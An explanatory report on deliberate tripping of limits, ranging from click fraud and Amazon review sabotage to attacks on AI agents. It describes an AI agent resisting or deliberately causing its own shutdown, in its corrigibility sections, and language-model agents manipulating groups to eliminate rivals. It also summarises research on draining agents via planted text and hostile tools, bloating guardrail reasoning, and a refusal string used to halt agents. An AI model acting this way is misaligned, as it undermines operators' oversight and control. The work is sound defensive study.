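No suspension was confirmed in this case. The owner thought the threat was probably empty, although Google's reports showed that suspicious traffic on the owner's sites had risen substantially over the previous month. Google had recently tightened its detection, which could also explain the rise. The company told KrebsOnSecurity that such sabotage was "extremely rare in practice" and that its enforcement systems take signs of sabotage into account. It also has a form for owners who think they are being attacked.

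### Fake praise for a competitor

Amazon suspends sellers who buy fake reviews. According to a 2018 investigation by The Verge, quoted in Longreads (2019), sellers quickly find ways to use each of Amazon's crackdowns against their competitors. Somebody bought fake five-star reviews for the products of a seller named Plansky, and Amazon accused Plansky of manipulating reviews and removed the listings.

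Plansky paid a consultant $2,500 for help with an appeal to Amazon, according to Newser's *Forget the Police Amazon Court Is the One to Fear*. The consultant, who handles about 100 sellers a month, advises clients to confess to something because Amazon dislikes it when sellers blame others. Plansky admitted giving discounts in exchange for reviews before Amazon banned the practice. Amazon rejected the appeal.

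Other sellers attacked their rivals with false safety complaints. Schneier on Security's *Fraudulent Tactics on Amazon Marketplace* quotes The Verge's account of sellers who bought a competitor's product, set it on fire, and posted a photo with the claim that it had exploded. Amazon quickly suspends sellers over safety claims, which is sensible if the claim is true but leaves little time to check it.

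Fake reviews are cheap compared with the harm they can do. beBOLD Digital, a marketing agency, reports that a service Amazon has sued advertised them at $30 each. Twenty would cost $600, about a quarter of the consultant's fee. Shopifreaks' *Amazon still has an employee-access black market problem* (2026) describes a seller whose account Amazon suspended over an alleged breach of its review rules, freezing $90,000. That seller isn't known to have been framed, but the amount suggests how much money a rival could tie up.

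Amazon has sued the suppliers. One case ended with an order transferring control of dozens of web addresses used to market fake reviews and seller accounts, according to ABA Journal's *Amazon sues review-selling websites, alleging fake online reviews*. This may make fake reviews harder to buy, but it doesn't punish the seller who ordered them for a competitor or restore the competitor's listings.

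Google and Amazon both treat the person who benefits from fake clicks or reviews as the likely culprit. That guess is usually right, but it fails when someone gives a competitor a small benefit, such as a few days of better ratings, to get them suspended.

### Buying shares up to the limit

China's stock exchanges don't let the price of an ordinary share rise or fall more than 10% in a day. Trading can continue at the limit but not beyond it. In principle this gives excited investors time to calm down. *Daily price limits and destructive market behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange to show that large investors tended to buy a share on the day its price hit the upper limit and sell it the next day.

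*Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect* (2017), a summary of the research, reports that investors with more than 10 million yuan in shares, as a group, bought 0.69% of a company's tradable shares on the day its price rose to the daily limit and sold 0.51% the day after. Small investors sold on the first day and bought on the second. When a share rose by 8% or 9% without reaching the limit, the large investors bought and resold much less.

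Once a share has risen 10%, anyone willing to pay more has to wait until the next morning, so the price often opens higher. In *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2015) examined ordinary shares on both mainland Chinese exchanges from 2000 to 2011 and found that shares that closed at their upper limit opened higher the next day 79.4% of the time.

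Suppose a company has 100 million tradable shares, and they start the day at 10 yuan each. At the rates above, the large investors would buy 690,000 shares as the price rose to 11 yuan and sell 510,000 of them the next day. If they paid 11 yuan a share and sold at 11.20, they would make 102,000 yuan before fees on the shares they sold. They would have about 7.6 million yuan at risk overnight, because Chinese rules don't allow investors to sell shares on the day they buy them.

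Chen, Gao and colleagues found that prices tended to fall back in the long run, and fell back further when large investors had bought more. This suggests that the small investors who bought on the second day overpaid.

A high price could attract large investors for other reasons, so the researchers also looked at 119 companies whose daily limit the exchange had tightened from 10% to 5% because of poor finances. The pattern of buying and reselling appeared at the 5% limit only after the change, and daily rises of more than 4% became more common. The tighter limit was supposed to steady these shares, but it let large investors reach the limit with a smaller price rise.

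Chen, Gao and colleagues call the result a magnet effect, but its cause differs from the one in most theories. The pension fund that rushed to sell before a halt would have preferred the market to stay open, whereas the large investors in Shenzhen wanted the price to reach the limit.

Price charts alone can't always show whether traders reached a limit out of fear or on purpose, but the next day's trades can help. A fund that sold in a panic has no particular reason to buy its shares back in the morning, whereas an investor who bought to reach the limit has to sell to make a profit. The remedies also differ, because a shorter halt gives frightened traders less to fear but discourages deliberate trips only if it also reduces the profit.

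Prices in China may not normally speed up near these limits. Wan and colleagues found that they slow down, a cooling-off effect, across all ordinary shares. Both findings could be right, since large investors might push some shares to the limit even if prices usually slow down near it.

### When does a deliberate trip pay?

All these people were weighing the same quantities, whether or not they did the sum. A deliberate trip pays when:

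chance of causing the halt × gain from it > cost of causing the loss + (chance of being caught × penalty)

Suppose a florist considers paying $100 to remove a competitor's adverts for a day. The service works 90% of the time, and each extra customer brings $20 in profit. With no risk of being caught, the attack pays if it would bring at least six extra customers when it works. With a 5% chance of paying $10,000 in damages, the expected penalty is $500 and the florist needs 34 extra customers. In this example, a small chance of being caught discourages the attack more than the price of the service does.

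The table compares the terms in the five cases. The penalty entries are partly guesses, because nobody has published figures for how often people who trip limits on purpose are caught.

| Case | Gain | Cost of causing the loss | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking out a bidder | A cheaper purchase | Almost nothing | Low, since a failed login doesn't prove who typed it |
| Exhausting a rival's adverts | A better position and more customers | About $100 a day | Low if the clicks look ordinary |
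| Threatening a website | $5,000 from each owner who pays | An email, if the threat is a bluff | Low if the sender stays anonymous |
| Framing an Amazon seller | A share of the rival's sales | About $30 a review | Low for the attacker, since Amazon punishes the victim |
| Pushing a share to its limit | Profit on resale | A large purchase, mostly recovered the next day | Uncertain, though some cases led to enforcement |

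In the first four cases, the attack was cheap because the attacker didn't pay for the loss that the limit measured. For instance, the advertiser paid for the fake clicks. The same would be true of someone who used failed payments to push a merchant over a card network's fraud threshold. The Shenzhen investors needed a lot of money, but they spent it on shares they could sell again. Their main risk was that the price would fall overnight.

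The cost also depends on how long the attacker needs the halt to last. A bidder only has to keep a rival out until the auction closes. A company that wants a competitor's adverts offline for a month would pay GoodGoogle about $3,000 at the daily rate, so the flat fee of $1,000 would be cheaper.

Expected penalties aren't always low. Another reader of the 2014 KrebsOnSecurity article, a former consultant, recalled tracing someone who sold a service for defrauding one of the consultant's clients and collected payments through that client's own payment system. The seller served six months for conspiracy to commit wire fraud and had to repay everything they had made.

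Some of the best evidence that investors trip limits only when they can easily profit comes from Shenzhen, where rules stop a share from rising or falling more than 10% in a day. Large investors exploited the upper limit, but Chen, Gao and colleagues found no sign that they pushed prices down to the lower limit to profit from it. To make money from a fall, an investor normally has to borrow shares, sell them and buy them back more cheaply, which was difficult in China.

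Someone may want to halt a company's system because they object to what it does, rather than to make money, and would make sacrifices that no competitor would. An operator who considers only what rivals could earn from a halt will underestimate how far such a person might go.

### Attempts that leave no record

These cases show that people trip limits deliberately, but not how often, because a successful attack may look like an ordinary failure. Wilbur and Zhu point out that a careful attacker makes fake clicks resemble real ones. If a researcher can identify the fake clicks, the advertiser could probably have identified them too and claimed a refund, which changes the data the researcher wants to study. Google's statement that sabotage is extremely rare has a similar weakness, since the company can count only the sabotage it recognises.

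Failed attempts are also missing from the record, which makes deliberate trips look more effective than they are. If 1,000 people tried to get a rival suspended, 100 succeeded, and journalists heard about only 20 of the successes, every known attempt would have worked, although the true success rate was 10%.

Some reported attacks may never have happened. A seller who bought fake reviews has a strong incentive to blame a competitor. Wilbur and Zhu cite a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies in which 42% said they had been victims of click fraud. Of those who described the type, 53% said that competitors had clicked on their adverts. But 38% of the agencies didn't know whether they had been victims, and the others probably couldn't always tell who had clicked.

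These problems affect the Shenzhen research least because the exchange records every trade, whether or not the price reaches the limit. The researchers could compare days when a share hit the limit with days when it fell just short, without waiting for a victim to complain. But they grouped the accounts by size, so their results show what large investors did on average, not which of them meant to push a price to its limit.

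## Can an outsider force an AI agent to halt?

An outsider can run up an AI agent's costs either to keep it spending without tripping the breaker (a drain) or to reach the threshold that trips it (a denial). Security researchers also call a drain a "denial of wallet", because the victim pays for the wasted computation. They often use "denial of service" for drains, delays and halts, so a paper with that phrase in its title may report tests of only one of them.

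Suppose a support agent answers 100 emails a day at 10 cents each, and an attacker can write emails that cost $1 each to process. The breaker trips when the day's spending reaches a set threshold.

| Daily threshold | Most a drain can cost in a day without a halt | Emails needed to halt the agent by the end of the day |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $39 | 40 |
| $25 | $14 | 15 |
| $15 | $4 | 5 |

Cutting the threshold from $50 to $15 reduces the maximum drain by about 90%, but it also lets the attacker halt the agent with an eighth as many emails. Halting it by midday, when its normal spending has reached only $5, takes five more emails at either threshold.

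An attacker who drains the operator's money earns nothing directly unless some of it goes to a service they own, whereas a denial of service could send the operator's customers to a rival.

### Drains that leave the task correct

An attack that drains an agent's resources can last longer if the agent still does its job, because nobody has an obvious reason to investigate. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *OTora*, built such an attack from two pieces of text. The first leads the agent to open a web page that the attacker controls. The second, on that page, sets off a long stretch of reasoning before the agent returns to its task.

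The tests covered agents that shop, handle email and operate a computer. A task that normally took 17 to 38 seconds took 170 to 360 seconds under attack. With Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, the shopping agent produced 9.7 times as much reasoning text, while its accuracy stayed at 95% to 96%.

The attack was less reliable when the researchers could see only the model's replies. With GPT-3.5, 58% of attempts got the shopping agent to open the page, and the page then took effect 82% of the time, so about 48% of full attempts would succeed. The equivalent rate was about 87% with Llama, where the researchers could use the model's internal calculations. Developing the first text for GPT-3.5 cost just under $10 in model fees. GPT-3.5 is old, and the success rate on current models could be quite different.

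Safeguards usually stop a run when the agent takes a wrong action, abandons its goal or breaks a policy. This attack causes none of these, so it wouldn't trip a breaker that counts errors. A breaker that counts spending would register the extra cost, but a tenfold rise doesn't prove interference, because *TokenCast* cites 30-fold differences between ordinary runs.

Li and colleagues treat a run that fails early as a success for the defence, because the wasted spending stops. But an attacker who wants denial of service would welcome that failure, so the paper's tests may understate what the same text could do to an agent with a tight budget.

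In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) caused much larger increases by controlling a tool that the agent uses. Their hostile tool gives the right answer only after the agent has made a series of long, needless calls. In tests with six models on 464 queries, the smallest average increase was 66-fold and the largest was 658-fold, from 87 output tokens a query to 57,255. Depending on the model and the set of queries, the attack worked and the agent still gave the right answer 76% to 96% of the time.

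At $10 per million tokens, the 658-fold increase would raise the cost of a query from less than a tenth of a cent to 57 cents. That is still a small sum, but the increase would matter to a company with 1,000 such queries a day, whose daily bill would rise from 87 cents to about $570.

Software that looked for suspicious behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of these attacks, because each call seemed to be a necessary step. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other work on the same computers. These results come from a simulator. To attack a real company, the attacker would first have to take over a tool that the agent already used or get the operator to connect a hostile one.

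### How a cap turns a drain into a denial

*Beyond Max Tokens* also tested caps on the tokens and tool calls in each session. The caps limited the cost, but with most models the attack adapted to use as much of the allowance as possible while still letting the agent finish its task. An attacker who didn't know the caps, or who meant to exceed them, would have interrupted the task.

*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a loss budget that an outsider could trip. Its attacker controls the replies from an outside service the agent already uses, such as a document search. Padding in a reply can stay in the agent's history and add to the cost of every later call. In one small test, 400 tokens of padding in a single reply added about 400 tokens to each of the next three calls. With padding in every reply, the extra text grew to about 1,200 tokens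 by the third of those calls.

If every reply adds T tokens, then over N calls the model reads this many tokens of old replies:

T × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of calls therefore roughly quadruples the cost, so an attack can become expensive even if each reply looks reasonable.

Of the 69 attack sessions the researchers priced, 51 cost more than a breaker threshold of 10 cents. The median attack session cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40, while none of the nine normal sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. Some attacks cost little because the agent gave up after a few turns. On one version of Llama, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns.

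In live tests, the researchers' software enforced limits on cost, text and tool calls. It halted 23 of 25 attack sessions before the next model call, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. These halts kept the bill down but interrupted the tasks. *Persistent Billable State* acknowledges that an attack can stop a task by using up the session's budget, whereas without a budget the attack keeps adding to the bill.

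Suppose an email task normally costs 3 cents, and a draining attack like *OTora* raises this to 30 cents without changing the result. Without a cap, the operator pays 30 cents and gets the finished task. With a 10-cent cap, the operator pays 10 cents and gets nothing. If the finished task is worth $5, the cap saves the operator 20 cents but loses them the $5 task. The cap may still be worth having, because it also limits the rare run that would cost thousands of dollars.

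The 10-cent limit also stopped legitimate work. In a separate test of 24 longer jobs with no attacker, it interrupted nine, each after the agent had completed nine of ten milestones. An outsider could stop a job that normally costs 9.5 cents by adding about half a cent of waste.

Few tool servers have limits of their own. The researchers audited the full code of 95 public projects for connecting agents to tools, and found a relevant safeguard in 17 and a cost limit in only one. They reported the problem to the maintainers of a widely used toolkit, who replied that the application running the agent should control what goes back into the model. The paper doesn't estimate how common these attacks are or why anyone would carry them out.

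### Making a guardrail reason for too long

An outsider may also be able to stop an agent without using up its budget, by keeping busy the guardrail that has to approve its actions. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages, files and messages that an agent would read. The agent has to wait while the guardrail reads the same material and gives its verdict.

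Six earlier methods of making models reason for longer had little effect on guardrails, increasing the length of their reasoning by a factor of only 1.11 to 1.20. Many of these methods try to distract the model with an unrelated problem, but a guardrail inspects the problem instead of solving it. The new text looks like part of a safety review, so the guardrail carries out the extra review, and its own output then leads it to write more in the same form.

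The researchers developed the text on one small, open guardrail model and tested it on eight models, including that one. Reasoning became 13 to 63 times longer, with the largest increase on DeepSeek-V3.2. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they had also used to test the six earlier methods, it became up to 28 times longer. The attacker didn't need to know which model the guardrail used or what instructions it had. Some of the eight models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were old by June 2026, so the results may not carry over to the strongest current models.

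The researchers then attacked four complete agent systems. For the coding agent and the team of agents, the table shows the text placement that produced the largest single increase.

| System | What the test measured | Average increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Reasoning text | 26 times | 36 times |
| Team of agents | Delay | 8 times | 148 times |
| Web shopping agent | Delay | 28 times | 131 times |
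| Desktop agent | Delay | 14 times | Not given |

The 148-fold delay occurred in the team of agents, where a single guardrail check took more than 12 minutes instead of about five seconds. When several agents shared one guardrail, one agent that had read planted text made the others wait about two minutes for their turn, and the team's output fell by 23%. An attacker could therefore slow down agents that had never read the text.

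The effect varied a lot with the task and with where the text appeared. In the team of agents, healthcare tasks used 12 times as much guardrail text on average, but legal tasks used only 1.3 times as much. The text had little effect when it appeared in the user's instructions, with an average slowdown of 1.6 times.

To attack the coding agent, the researchers planted text in a project's introductory file, which the agent reads early and keeps in its history. They estimate that safety checks on a typical task would then take almost an hour instead of about two minutes. The file would also affect later sessions, including other developers' sessions. Once the researchers had found text that worked, adapting it for another project cost about 7 cents.

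The desktop test is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do. The guardrail's developers had trained it to give short verdicts, and the researchers got long ones by forcing the model to keep writing past its normal stopping point. Someone who could only plant text in a document probably could not do that.

*From Shield to Target* argues that more capable models are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more closely, but its results on this are mixed. On web guardrails, the same text slowed DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, about sevenfold, but it slowed GPT-4o mini 28-fold.

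### When the guardrail runs out of time

An operator could cut the guardrail off after a fixed time or amount of text. Allowing the agent's action at that point (failing open) could let an unsafe action through, while blocking it (failing closed) would stop the agent's action, as the attacker wanted.

The researchers tested the web shopping agent with a 30-second limit, setting the software to either allow or block actions after a timeout. Without an attack, the agent completed five of ten tasks. Under attack, it completed six when the software allowed actions and three when it blocked them. Ten tasks are too few for these differences to mean much, but the effect on individual actions is clearer. The software stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions when set to block. When it was set to allow, the agent entered payment details and submitted a purchase without a review.

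A cap on the length of the guardrail's answer caused the same problem in the team of agents. The guardrail reached the cap before giving a verdict, and the software passed on malicious content that the guardrail would normally have blocked. A common filter for hidden instructions also failed, because it rated the planted text as almost certainly harmless.

A breaker that counts these timeouts as blocked actions could halt the agent completely. The web agent averaged more than three blocks a task, and Claude Code's automatic mode pauses after three in a row. Such a breaker, with a similar limit, would probably have stopped some of these runs.

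A slow guardrail could also trip a spending limit if its own cost counts towards the agent's budget. In the worst shopping task, the guardrail used 168,045 tokens. At $1 per million tokens, that is about 17 cents, above the 10-cent threshold in *Persistent Billable State*. Neither paper tested this combination.

### Provoking false alarms

A guardrail can also produce a wrong result quickly. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) triggered false alarms in safety classifiers, which label requests as safe or unsafe. A phrase of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier from Meta, reject more than 97% of harmless requests.

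That attack required a lot of access. The researchers used the classifier's internal calculations to find the phrase, and they assumed the attacker could alter the template that the victim's software adds to each request. When they could see only the model's replies, they succeeded less than 16% of the time on GPT-4o. Phrases developed on Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7% of the time.

*From Shield to Target* later produced false alarms on a newer model. In normal runs, the coding agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 never rated an action as high-risk. After reading the planted text, it rated some legitimate actions as medium- or high-risk, which could block them.

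A much simpler trigger worked on Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Anthropic had published a string that made Claude refuse to continue, so that developers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* describes how outsiders could use the string to stop an application, and reports that Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026.

Olejnik, a security researcher, warned that a string of this kind could be in a document's footer, a pasted log or a bug ticket, and could end a run before the model finished its checks. The effect of words that merely sound dangerous is less predictable, because it depends on the model's policy and the context. The damage depends on how much work the halt stops. If one run reviews 100 documents and the first contains the string, the other 99 may go unreviewed.

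### Attacks outside the laboratory

People have used Claude's test string outside the laboratory. Frichette notes that it appeared in malware, presumably to stop AI tools from analysing the program. In *The Refusal String Attack*, tom (2026), an AI agent built on Claude, reports that its sessions failed after it read a discussion page where someone had left the string. The string remained in the agent's saved history, so the person running it had to clear the history as well as filter out the string in future. The agent's account is weak evidence of who left the string or why.

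Neither case involved a loss threshold. The string caused the refusal directly, so the attacker didn't have to make the agent waste money first.

Security companies have also found hidden instructions on live websites that seem intended to stop AI agents. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, lists denial of service among the aims of the instructions it found. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also lists denial of service among the aims of its ten verified examples. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google found instructions meant to keep agents from retrieving a page's content.

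Some of these instructions may come from site owners who don't want automated visitors, not from anyone with a grudge against a particular operator. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, 2026) describes a growing conflict between websites and the AI systems that read them. In its tests, models obeyed such instructions at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and keeping the page's structure lowered it.

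If 20 agents each read such a page and each has an independent 8% chance of obeying it, there is an 81% chance that at least one obeys. If one breaker covers the whole fleet, a large enough loss by one agent could halt all 20.

Finding an instruction on a website doesn't show that it ever stopped an agent. As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an outsider has deliberately tripped a working agent's loss budget, though a successful attack could go unrecognised. Most of the laboratory studies measured cost or delay, so they can't show how often such an attack would succeed.

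## Would a competing agent, or the agent itself, cause the halt?

If an agent and its competitor buy in the same auctions, the competitor can use up the agent's budget by bidding against it and making it pay more. This doesn't require planted text or a hostile tool.

### Bidding to exhaust a rival

*Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders* (Benoît and Krishna, 1999) explains why a bidder might push up the price of an item it doesn't expect to win. In one example, two bidders compete for item A and then for item B. The first bidder has $13 to spend and the second has $11. The price of each item rises until one bidder drops out.

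| Item | Worth to the first bidder | Worth to the second bidder | Price without budgets | Price with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $14 | $8 | $8 | $11 |
| B | $3 | $3 | $3 | $2 |

Without budgets, the second bidder would drop out of the first auction, for item A, at $8. Item B would then sell for its full value of $3, and the second bidder would gain nothing. With budgets, the second bidder keeps bidding for A until the price reaches $11. The first bidder still wins A but has only $2 left, so the second bidder gets B for $2 and gains $1. The first bidder's profit falls from $6 to $3.

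The tactic can backfire, because if the first bidder dropped out at $10, the second would pay $10 for an item worth $8. The first bidder has no reason to drop out before $11, but the second can be sure of this only because, in the model, both know each other's budgets and valuations.

A bidder can also deplete a rival's budget by letting it win. *Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions with Incomplete Information* gives an example in which a bidder with 130 to spend faces one with 60. The first item is worth 60 and the second 200. If the richer bidder wins the first item, it must pay 60 for the second, because the rival still has all its money. If the rival instead wins the first item for 35, it has 25 left, and the richer bidder gets the second item for 25. The richer bidder prefers to lose the first item once its price passes 30.

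Real bidders also consider their rivals' budgets. Benoît and Krishna cite an account of the US government's radio licence auctions in which the telephone company GTE made a point of estimating what its rivals could spend. The account also describes the advantage of bidding on less important licences so that rivals have less to spend elsewhere. Pitchik and Schotter (1988), in *Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions*, tested such auctions experimentally and found that budgets changed how people bid and that theory generally predicted the prices well.

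### When the tactic would work on a purchasing agent

A purchasing agent with a daily spending cap is in much the same position as the first bidder. To exploit the cap, a rival has to know roughly how much the agent has left to spend. It also has to compete with the agent again before the cap resets, or it gains nothing from running down the budget.

The operator may be able to raise the cap in time, but this is profitable only if the remaining items are worth more to the agent that has run out of money than to its rival. With more money, the first bidder could compete for item B, but the second would then bid up to $3, which is all that B is worth to either of them.

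A breaker could make the tactic more rewarding. In the example, the second bidder still has to bid more than the $2 the first has left to win B. If the first bidder were an agent whose breaker tripped at $11 of spending, the second could get B for almost nothing and gain about $3 instead of $1. But a breaker that counted only losses wouldn't trip, because the first bidder made a profit on A.

A low budget can also be an advantage. In another of Benoît and Krishna's examples, item A is worth $10 to both bidders and item B is worth $6. If both arrive with at least $16, they bid away all the profit. If one brings $11 and the other $5, the poorer bidder wins A for $5 and gains $5, while the richer one gets B for nothing and gains $6. An operator might therefore want rivals to know that its agent has a tight cap.

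### What competing AI agents have done

In most of the relevant experiments, agents competed as sellers, and they often settled on high prices instead of driving them down. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) simulated two firms over 100 rounds. When a language model faced a program that always played the competitive equilibrium, the model gradually came to play it too. When two language models faced each other, prices rose above the equilibrium level and stayed there.

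*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) found that language models could exploit a rival's fixed rule. Against simple programs that undercut the latest price, the models set high prices, which the programs followed. This probably raised the rivals' profits too. When only language models competed, prices ranged from near the monopoly level to the competitive equilibrium, depending on how the researchers set up the agents.

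In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), by contrast, sellers undercut each other until they were selling below cost. A price war like this could trip a breaker. Suppose two sellers each lose $100 a day, and one has a breaker that trips at $500 in losses. After five days the breaker halts that seller, and the other has the market to itself. But the remaining seller has also lost $500, so it benefits from the price war only if it can earn that back before its rival returns. *Agent Bazaar* describes the undercutting as a spiral that harms the whole market, not as a plan to remove a competitor.

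The nearest thing to sabotage appears in the survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), which describes language-model agents that claimed false identities, made up stories and manipulated a group to eliminate rivals.

None of these works reports an agent deliberately tripping a rival's breaker. This is weak evidence that agents wouldn't do so, since studies of pricing and group manipulation give them little opportunity. Researchers could test this more directly by running the two-item auction with AI agents, telling one agent its rival's cap, and checking whether that agent bids more for item A than when the rival has no cap.

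### Why an agent might trip its own breaker

An agent may have its own reasons to cause a halt. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied an AI system that has a shutdown button and chooses the action with the highest expected score. The programmers have to decide what score the system gets for shutting down when someone presses the button.

Suppose an agent scores 10 points if it carries on, and there is a 20% chance of a halt. The agent can either remove the chance of a halt or raise it to 90% by doing slightly worse work, which lowers its score by one point if it carries on. The table shows its expected score for each choice.

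| Score for a halt | Leave the chance alone | Prevent the halt | Cause the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **8.4** | **9.0** | 2.7 |
| 8 | **9.6** | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 11.0 | 9.0 | **14.4** |

If a halt is worth 2 points, the agent does best by preventing it, and if it is worth 15, by causing it. The agent leaves the chance of a halt alone only if a halt is worth between 5 and about 10.1 points. If interfering lowered the agent's score by a tenth of a point instead of a whole one, this range would shrink to between 9.5 and about 10. The easier it is for an agent to influence the halt, the more precisely the programmers have to set the number of points a halt is worth.

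Soares and colleagues warn that an agent might deliberately do harm to make people press the stop button if it strongly prefers a halt but can't reach the button itself. With a loss-triggered breaker, the agent wouldn't have to persuade anyone, because the losses would cause the halt.

An operator could accidentally make an agent prefer being halted. Suppose a training program gives an agent 1 point for a finished task, −1 for a failed one and 0 for a halted run. On a task with a 70% chance of failure, the agent expects −0.4 points if it carries on, so a halt is better. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) mentions a similar case, in which a program learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. Scoring a halt as −1 would create the opposite problem, because the agent would then prefer to carry on even with a task it would almost certainly fail.

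### Making the agent indifferent

No fixed score for a halt suits every task, because the value of carrying on keeps changing. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed making the agent indifferent to the halt instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the programmers adjust the score so that the agent always expects the same from a halt as from carrying on:

score if halted = shutdown score + (expected score if not halted − expected shutdown score)

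In the example above, a halt would be worth 10 points if the agent left the chance of a halt alone and 9 if it interfered, so interfering would always lose it a point.

One defect is that the agent becomes indifferent to whether its halts work. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses its shutdown button. Similarly, an agent that delegates work would have no reason to spend any money making sure its helpers stop when it does.

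The other defect gives the agent a new reason to trip the breaker. Suppose the agent will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If the agent does nothing, it expects 5 points. If it first builds a device that presses the button on tails, only heads avoids a halt, and heads is worth 10 points. The formula then makes a halt worth 10 points too, so the agent expects 10 points whichever way the coin lands.

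A trading agent with this scoring rule could plan to trip its breaker by running up losses whenever a trade began badly. Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of calculating the expected score might solve this problem, but that the first defect would be harder to fix. They concluded that no known proposal met all their requirements. Thornley, an Oxford philosopher, likewise defines the shutdown problem as designing a useful agent that shuts down on command and tries neither to prevent nor to cause the command.

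Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, defend the opposite approach of giving an AI system the goal of shutting down. If the system became capable enough to escape human control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would also warn people about what it could do. They argue that the danger of such a system manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious, and that a system with access to its own off button would simply press it. Without that button, a loss-triggered breaker would be a poor match for this goal, because the system could get itself shut down by causing losses.

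These arguments concern agents that consistently maximise a score, which today's language models may not do. None of these works tests whether a current model would trip its own breaker. In Lin and colleagues' budget tests, models kept predicting success on runs that later failed. This looks more like overconfidence than a tendency to seek a halt, but the tests weren't designed to detect such a tendency.

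### How halts distort learning

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn from its halts. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting boxes indoors and 1 point for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though the outdoor work matters more. A refund agent could similarly learn to avoid complicated claims if its breaker often tripped on them.

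Some learning methods avoid this. Q-learning, a standard method, judges an action by assuming the agent will make the best choice at the next step, so a forced stop there doesn't count against the action. Another method, Sarsa, uses whatever the agent actually did next, including a forced stop. Orseau and Armstrong prove that an agent using Q-learning eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

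The proof requires the agent to ignore some halts early on, because if a halt always took effect in a certain situation, the agent might never learn what would have happened next. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, the agent ignores about 14% of halts after 1,000 steps and 7% after a million, though a different setting would lower both figures. An operator couldn't let an agent ignore a breaker on live payments, so this kind of learning would have to take place in a simulation.

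Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly towards higher rewards, could easily be made safe in this way. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the result depends on what the method optimises. A method that only maximises total reward takes halts into account and may learn to avoid them.

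Methods that ignore halts have drawbacks too. In one of Langlois and Everitt's tests, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with methods that ignore halts also ignored this damage and drank the whisky. An agent that ignored halts completely would have no reason to leave its work in good order before a scheduled halt.

### Learning from another agent's halts

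Halting one agent can change what another learns. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is too close. Bob's car learns to follow closely, because it loses a few points for doing so but arrives sooner. Adam then can't brake safely when the road is snowy. Bob never interrupted his own car, so a learning method that corrects only for an agent's own halts wouldn't prevent this.

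El Mhamdi and colleagues also consider a malicious Adam who brakes to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit. A company could use the same tactic against a rival's purchasing agent by tripping the agent's breaker whenever the agent bid for a certain kind of item. The agent might then learn to stop bidding for those items, and the company would keep benefiting after the halt ended.

Their remedy is to tell every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and to have them all discard those steps instead of learning from them. They prove that this works if the result of a step doesn't affect whether it counts as interrupted. A loss-triggered breaker can violate that condition, because a bad result trips it.

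Suppose an action earns $1 nine times out of ten but loses $50 and trips the breaker the tenth time, for an average loss of $4.10. If the operator discards every step on which the breaker tripped, the agent sees only the successes and learns that the action earns $1. To avoid this, the operator has to keep the step that caused the loss and discard only what happened after the halt.

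## How can a breaker be made expensive to trip on purpose?

The refund agent's $700 threshold costs the company the least if nobody wants the agent to halt. Now suppose a rival wants it to halt. A one-day halt costs the company $1,500 in lost profit, and in the worst case the rival gets every missed sale and gains the full $1,500. The rival can cause wrongful refunds, spending 50 cents for each dollar the company loses.

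On an average day the agent already issues $200 of wrongful refunds, so the rival needs to add only $500 to trip the breaker. That costs the rival $250 and leaves it a profit of $1,250. The company loses $3,500, which is the $3,000 halt cost plus the $500 of extra refunds.

Raising the threshold makes the attack more expensive, but it also lets real faults run for longer.

| Threshold | Cost of a deliberate trip | Company's expected daily cost without attacks |
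|---|---|---|
| $700 | $250 | $7.90 |
| $1,000 | $400 | $10 |
| $2,000 | $900 | $20 |
| $3,200 | $1,500 | $32 |

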